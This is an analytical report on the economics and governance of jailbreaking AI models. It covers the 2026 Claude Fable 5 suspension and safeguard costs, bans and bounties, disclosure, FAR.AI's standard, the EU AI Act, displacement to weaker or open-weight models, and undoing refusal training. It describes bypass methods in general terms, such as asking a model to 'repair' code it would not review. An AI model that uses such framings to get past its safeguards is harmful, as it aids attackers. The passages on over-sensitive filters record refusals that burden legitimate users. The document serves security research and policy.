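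A refusal usually does less harm than a ban, since the user can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. This smaller harm justifies blocking some harmless requests when answering might help someone with a weapon. However, refusals burden people such as chemists more. Refusal rates don't measure how a blocked request affects the person who needed an answer.

Users can't challenge a refusal they don't know about, as when Anthropic secretly weakened answers, but telling users also helps attackers. A provider can compromise by naming the general topic, such as biology, without revealing the classifier's score or the words that triggered it. A provider that charges for blocked requests could refund the charge after a successful appeal.

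#### Bans

A ban stops an attacker from using the same account again, and it can protect victims while investigators work. An honest customer banned by mistake can lose saved work or a tool their business depends on. Unlike an organised attacker, they probably have no replacement account ready.

Appeals can correct mistakes without undoing most of the protection. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them by mistake, and everyone appeals. If reviewers restore 80% of the innocent accounts and 2% of the attackers' accounts, 40 honest customers and 19 attackers get their accounts back. The other 931 attackers stay banned and have spent time appealing. The reviewers should be people who can see the context, because rerunning the classifier that caused the ban would probably repeat its mistake.

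The provider should also tell customers roughly why it banned them. A chemist can't explain a series of flagged requests unless told that they were about chemistry. In urgent cases, the provider could suspend the account first, give the reason later, and set a deadline for a human decision.

Customers who don't appeal may be innocent too, so the number of successful appeals understates the number of wrongful bans. A provider could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all its bans and publishing the share they would reverse.

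## What do bug bounties, standards and laws add?

Bug bounties help developers find jailbreaks before criminals use them, standards help them judge which jailbreaks matter and which defences to install, and laws can force them to act. All three still have gaps. Many researchers have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak, few official rules clearly require tests against attackers who adapt, and developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The lack of an agreed measure became a practical problem in June 2026, when a disputed jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5.

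### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

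Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their paper, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. Some of the flaws were already public, and the researchers had planted others. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

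Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

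The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them.

#### The government's reasons

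In a letter to Anthropic warning of curbs on top AI models, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters. But Bloomberg reported that he cited laws on this kind of risk without explaining why the restrictions were necessary (NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

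White House adviser David Sacks gave another reason, writing that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had.

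The government did have some grounds for caution. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and outsiders had bypassed one of them within days. Officials could not immediately know how much else the technique would unlock.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the answer was very little. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison covers only Amazon's examples. But Moussouris, who had read the paper, also thought it showed ordinary defensive work.

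#### Criticism from outside

More than 50 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly in future (Poireault, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They conceded that Anthropic's newest models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models could do the same. Alex Stamos, who led the group, said that Fable 5 could not find all the flaws in a program as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Most signatories had probably not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what the researchers found.

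Others doubted that the order was legal. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Customers normally use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy, and experts said that the export rules don't cover remote access. A department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

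Anthropic's repair also drew criticism. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could block the technique without making the model worse at defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the repair had this effect, because Fable 5 now passes some routine debugging to a weaker model. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they cannot avoid the filter. She expects other American developers to make their filters too sensitive to avoid similar treatment.

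Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests, which supports her, but the company has not published how many more. The repair therefore added an unknown burden for defenders while blocking work that several other models could do for attackers.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, two for what it gives the attacker and two for how soon it could cause harm. Each axis roughly corresponds to a term in the attacker's calculation.

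| Axis | What raises the score | Closest term in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | the attacker gets abilities that existing tools don't provide | V, the gain from a success |
| Breadth | the same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | n, the number of uses |
| Ease of weaponisation | someone who has the technique needs little skill or effort to use it | c, the cost of each use |
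| Discoverability | the technique is public or easy to find | C, the one-time cost of developing it |

The total gives a provisional level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if a developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop the assessment and assign level 0.

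Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have provided a large capability gain if no other tool could have found it. A jailbreak that does the same today is at level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique also added nothing to what attackers could already do, so it would be at level 0. That rating would suit the company that drafted the scale, because the technique was the government's reason for acting. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason for someone independent to do the scoring.

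Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also has a drawback. Jailbreaks of a well-protected model fall towards level 0 if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. That is reasonable when scoring one jailbreak, since an attacker could use the competitor's model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them.

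### Bounties and disclosure

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a weakness to the company that can fix it. Bounties usually work alongside coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the company a few months to repair it before publishing. Software companies accepted this only after long disputes. The delay gives them time to fix a flaw before criminals can learn of it from the publication, and the deadline makes it harder for them to ignore the report.

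#### What bounties pay and find

Rewards for jailbreaks can be large, but few people collect them. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

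That is about $15 per hour of attack, which is cheap for the company but low pay for an expert. A skilled criminal might earn more by using or selling the same jailbreak. Bounties therefore work best on people who would not have sold a jailbreak and who want recognition or some payment for work they enjoy.

A bounty lowers n if it leads to a repair before the method spreads. Bounties led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers after testers exploited the gap between the separate filters on requests and answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that outside testing changes a defence.

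#### Why researchers may not report what they find

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argues that researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which created the leaderboard of jailbreak prices.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic have concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude them from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work and relies on feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a method and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal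 jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

The existing routes come with conditions. In their bug bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply for a place and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be allowed to warn the competitor. The developer decides how serious a finding is, under rules the researcher can't see, and has an interest in calling it minor.

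Testing can also break a company's terms of use, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a violation. The company has a reason to avoid such reports too, because a written record that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it later.

Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on a date with Anthropic. However, Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe Anthropic opened the channel because of the pressure after the suspension. Their reason is that weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous but still have a closed programme.

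The suspension might have the opposite effect on other companies, because a company has a reason to discourage people from looking for flaws if one report can take its product off the market for nearly three weeks. Nolan reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that AI companies might become less open with the government. A published severity scale could help by making the consequences of a report more predictable.

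#### A clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their scoring rules, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive each report, score it, notify every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. It would also publish how long each company took to repair flaws.

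Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. The tool is at an early stage, and companies don't have to respond to the reports.

The proposal would probably help with jailbreaks that work on several models, which no single company can deal with. But a collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. Deadlines are also harder to set for AI than for ordinary software, because a software patch can remove a flaw completely, while a retrained filter may still let through a reworded version of the same jailbreak. Publishing even a general description of the jailbreak could help someone find that version.

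### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

A minimum standard addresses a different problem: some companies don't install defences that their competitors already use. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard in July 2026, covers cybersecurity and weapons capable of mass casualties. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of a listed jailbreak works reliably.

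Timm and colleagues argue that a company can at least be expected to use publicly described defences that several of its competitors already have in their products. They chose this standard to avoid deciding how much security is enough, which would require knowing who will attack and how. They recommend using separate filters on requests and answers, monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, training the model to rank instructions by source, and testing it against combinations of known jailbreaks.

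A failure is more informative than a pass. If a simple combination of public techniques works reliably on a model, its developer has missed something that others have fixed. But the random search tried only 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations of the 67 components. Even if all 1,000 fail, up to about 300,000 in every 100 million could still work, by the rule of three.

The standard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues plan to add later. A company could therefore pass by blocking the listed techniques and still be vulnerable to a patient expert. The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this is a real possibility, because FAR.AI's search could not break the model but the UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in it.

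It is too early to know whether the standard has changed what companies do. Grok 4.5 resisted biology jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3, but it was no better in the other four domains. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 before FAR.AI published the standard, so the standard can't explain the improvement. Companies that fail face no penalty, though the leaderboard makes the failure public.

### The EU AI Act

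The most detailed binding rules are in the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their defences must address data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data. A résumé-scoring system would normally be covered, so its supplier would have to consider manipulation such as hidden text in applications.

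Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The two articles apply from different dates. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it.

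| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | the European Commission can enforce Article 55 with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 55, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15, for most high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery |

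Neither article uses the term "adaptive attack". Article 15 states the required result but leaves the choice of tests to technical standards, and slow progress on those standards was one reason for the delay. Article 55's "adversarial testing" could mean replaying a list of old jailbreaks or hiring experts to invent new ones. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, is somewhat stricter because it calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

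Article 15 doesn't apply yet, so it can't have had much direct effect. The evidence on Article 55 is mixed. FAR.AI tests released models for the EU's AI Office, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so regulators can get independent results. But in July 2026, almost a year after Article 55 took effect, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for models from Google, which had signed the code, and SpaceXAI, which had signed the code's safety chapter as xAI. The Commission could not impose fines until the following month, so enforcement has barely been tested.

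### The US executive order

On 2 June 2026, a week before the release of Fable 5, the US president signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order sets up a clearinghouse through which government agencies coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. In July, the White House launched a body to check reported flaws and decide which repairs are most urgent (Moussouris). This is probably the clearinghouse the order called for. Such a clearinghouse helps to fix the software that attackers target, but it does not test whether an AI model resists jailbreaks.

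Adaptive testing of the models themselves depends largely on what companies agree to. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for the government's research. Government testers with this access can attack a model, study its responses and try again before the public can use it. Anthropic also wants a common but voluntary security standard for the industry.

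These promises are a change in practice, though the order may not have caused them. Anthropic made them on the day the government lifted the export controls, and it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. According to Nolan, an official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. If the government enforces this, the threat of another suspension may influence companies more than the order does. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear, public criteria.

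### ETSI and NIST guidance

ETSI, a European standards body, published a security standard for AI systems in early 2026, based largely on a British code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers who follow it must test a system's security before releasing it, and should use independent testers with relevant skills. The standard doesn't require those testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, so a company could comply with a fairly weak test. It is also voluntary, although a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

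NIST's guidance is also voluntary, but it is clearer about adaptive attacks. Its taxonomy of attacks advises researchers to evaluate new defences against strong adaptive attacks. In January 2025, NIST's AI institute reported that existing attacks had hijacked an agent 11% of the time in a set of simulated tasks, while new attacks developed against that agent's model succeeded 81% of the time.

There is little public evidence that either body's guidance has changed how companies test. Developers now commonly report the results of adaptive attacks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1's coding agent, but researchers had been asking for such tests since at least 2018. Measuring the guidance's own effect would mean comparing companies' testing before and after they adopted it, which requires companies to publish how they tested as well as whether they passed.

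## Do higher costs deter attackers or send them elsewhere?

Higher costs deter some attackers, who give up when a model refuses them, and send others to models that are easier to break. Nobody has measured the proportion of each. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to an easier target instead of disappearing.

### The price of the weakest model

If several models would serve an attacker equally well, the cost of the attack is the cost of breaking the weakest one:

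C = min(C₁, C₂, … Cₖ)

In chemistry, Timm and colleagues put the usage fees for finding a universal jailbreak at $102 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. An attacker who would accept either model pays $102, and would still pay $102 if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as hard to break. Even if SpaceXAI made Grok as hard to break as Fable 5, the attacker could turn to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost $307 to $581 depending on the domain. Timm and colleagues therefore warn that terrorists could "shop around" for a model that helps them.

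But models differ in ability, so attackers don't always want the cheapest one. Breaking the stronger model pays if

V(strong) − V(weak) > C(strong) − C(weak)

With the chemistry figures, the right-hand side is more than about $14,000. A petty fraudster wouldn't pay that for slightly better text, but a gang that expects an extra $50,000 from a more capable model might. Safeguards on the best model can therefore keep its additional abilities from small criminals even if they don't prevent the crime.

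Switching also takes time and leaves traces. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a refused attacker tries one model after another until they give up, get noticed or find one they can break. For the table, suppose that attackers try four models in random order and 30% give up after each refusal. Suppose also that well-defended models always refuse and the others always help.

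| Well-defended models | Attackers who eventually get help |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 93% |
| 2 of 4 | 82% |
| 3 of 4 | 63% |
| 4 of 4 | 0% |

The first company to improve its defences stops about 7% of attackers, and the last one stops the remaining 63%. Attackers who already know which model is weakest skip the search, so they get help until all four models are well defended. They can learn this from a public ranking like FAR.AI's, but they could also learn it from a forum.

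The 30% figure is invented, because no study has counted how many attackers give up. Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is usually incomplete. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. It found displacement in 26% of observations, and in 27% it found that crime also fell at targets nobody had protected. But attackers can switch chatbots much more easily than burglars can find a different street, so displacement may be more common among AI systems.

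Car theft shows that a defence deters attackers more effectively when it protects every target. Webb (1994) compared several countries in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and thefts fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones.

### What attackers have done

The most detailed field evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions for the report *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (cited in Small Wars Journal, 2026). The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*) to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices.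 Juelich writes that they "successfully circumvented some safeguards" (quoted in ADF Magazine).

Juelich told AFP that the factions also had dedicated AI units and trained members to use chatbots (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). Training spreads one member's successful method to the whole group. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW they had seen extremists elsewhere exchange prompts and split the price of ChatGPT subscriptions.

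These interviews are direct evidence that safeguards did not keep a determined group from getting help with conventional weapons. They are much weaker evidence of displacement, because people use several chatbots for ordinary reasons, such as price or what is already on their phone. Showing displacement would require evidence that one model refused to help members and they then got the same help from another. The interviews also cover only people who had left the group, and some of them may have used older models with weaker safeguards.

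The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but that Juelich found the group's use of AI "remains conventional". Stronger filters on chemistry and biology might be one reason. A lack of materials, skill or interest would also explain this, so the case can't show that the filters deterred anyone.

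The logs that Cisco Talos collected contain just one clearer example of switching, in which the attacker met refusals and moved to a model without safeguards.

### Open-weight models

An attacker can avoid providers by downloading an open-weight model. Filters, bans and monitoring run on a provider's computers, so they don't apply to a copy on the attacker's own machine. The model may still refuse some requests, but people who have the parameters can often easily undo refusal training, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July 2026. The developer can't recall or repair downloaded copies. The attacker spends almost nothing to break safeguards and risks punishment only for the crime itself.

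In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. In tests by CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI models, GLM-5.2 did block some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models, and it helped to develop cyber exploits.

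GLM-5.3 seems no better protected than its predecessor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and their choice of attacks could have favoured Claude. But SaferAI and CAISI had found similar weaknesses in the earlier version.

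#### How far behind they are

The main drawback of an open-weight model for an attacker is that it is less capable than the best closed models. In October 2026, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and their ranges overlap, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

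The gap is smaller for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on a combined index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

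These estimates depend on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may better indicate how far switching to an open model sets an attacker back.

A few months' difference between models can matter in a long attack. AISI tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete break-in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It cost an estimated $46 per attempt, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cybersecurity even when it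 was released.

#### What the delay is worth

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Fasano and colleagues say that vetted defenders using Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's parameters, though for only two weeks, while selected security partners evaluated the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

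Attackers can already do some serious work with open-weight models. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A criminal who wants such an attack has little reason to spend more than $14,200 looking for a jailbreak of Fable 5. Mozilla could make the attack less valuable by delivering its fixes sooner, whichever model the criminal used.

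It is less clear how much harm has followed. Lambert had argued that little had changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by that argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but was "nervous about it". One reason Lambert gives for standing by it is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website. The disclosures don't settle the question, because they are records of flaws that people found, including those that defenders found first, rather than of attacks that an open-weight model made possible.

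#### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers can make some open-weight models harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the models never learn it. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions gives weaker protection, because further training can easily undo the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities.

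The protection has a large gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could supply what the model lacked. The method also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because attacking software takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing it. Filtering out those skills would make a model much worse at programming.

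### Does a broken safeguard give the attacker full value?

A jailbreak might get an answer but make it worse, which would lower V. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss. Checking the quality of harmful answers is difficult, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They compared the jailbroken models' accuracy with the original models' accuracy. It fell by up to 92%, and jailbreaks that succeeded equally often could reduce it by very different amounts.

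The loss can change whether an attack is profitable. The fraudster whose method cost $10,000 makes $5 per target when each success brings in $60. If worse answers cut the income from each success to $30, the profit falls to $2 per target and the fraudster needs 5,000 targets to break even instead of 2,000.

However, defenders can't count on this loss. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that it shrinks as models become more capable. A likely explanation is that a jailbreak often buries the request in a confusing prompt, and a better model is less affected by the confusion. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best jailbreak lowered the model's score on cybersecurity tasks by less than one percentage point, which fits this pattern. The two papers are therefore compatible, but the newer one is a better guide to the models attackers most want to break.

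Even a small loss of accuracy at each step could add up over a long project. If an attacker has a 95% chance of getting each step right, a ten-step project succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless the attacker spots the mistakes. An expert would correct many of them, so the loss mainly protects against novices.

### How long does a cost barrier last?

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of attacks fell as fast, a $14,200 attack would cost about $1,100 after one year and $84 after two.

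Falling AI prices will probably not make a given system cheaper to attack. Much of the fall comes from new, cheaper models that match the scores of older ones, but an attacker who wants to break Fable 5 has to send requests to Fable 5, at whatever price Anthropic charges. The number of requests needed also depends on the defences, which Anthropic can repair. AISI measured a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed for biology jailbreaks while computing continued to get cheaper.

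The cost of an attack also includes labour. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about $330 in queries but took months to develop. If that work cost $50,000, a 13-fold fall in query fees would save about $305, or 0.6% of the total. The saving would be much larger if AI agents could do the development work. Google's experiments suggest that better models make better attackers, since Gemini 4 Argon broke scenarios that older Gemini models could not.

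A barrier can also disappear suddenly if someone publishes a working method. Attackers may not need to break a model once an open-weight one has the same abilities. Open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so this may happen before falling prices have made much difference. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a cost of $14,200 would still be about $3,900 after six months.

### Is the defenders' money well spent?

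Defenders often spend far more than a single attacker. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cost an estimated 50 times FAR.AI's lower limit on the cost of finding one. But a repair works against everyone who would have used the same weakness, while attackers who don't share their methods each have to pay to develop their own. A safeguard's cost is better compared with the harm it prevents than with one attacker's spending.

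Displacement reduces that benefit. If attacks on one company's model would cause harm H, and a share s of it moves to other models when the company stops them, the public gains

H × (1 − s)

Suppose a company spends $10 million on safeguards that stop attacks that would have caused $50 million in harm. If half the harm moves elsewhere, the safeguards prevent $25 million and are worth the money. If 90% moves, they prevent only $5 million. They break even when 80% moves. The company may still benefit above that point because it avoids lawsuits and bad publicity, even when victims are no better off.

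*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) studies a related problem, in which everyone's security depends on whoever makes the least effort. The party that gains least from effort relative to its cost sets the level of security for everyone, and the others have no reason to do more because their extra spending achieves nothing. AI companies fit this description only partly, because attackers value the best models and some give up before finding the weakest. To the extent that they do fit, a dollar spent defending the weakest model does more good than a dollar spent defending the strongest, which supports a minimum standard.

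AI companies could measure how many attackers move elsewhere better than outside researchers can. When one company tightens a filter, the others could check whether flagged requests on that topic increase over the following weeks, and whether they come from the payment cards or internet addresses behind the blocked requests. A rise about as large as the drop in flagged requests at the first company would be good evidence that attackers had moved. If there were no rise, some attackers might have given up, but others might have switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where no company would see them.
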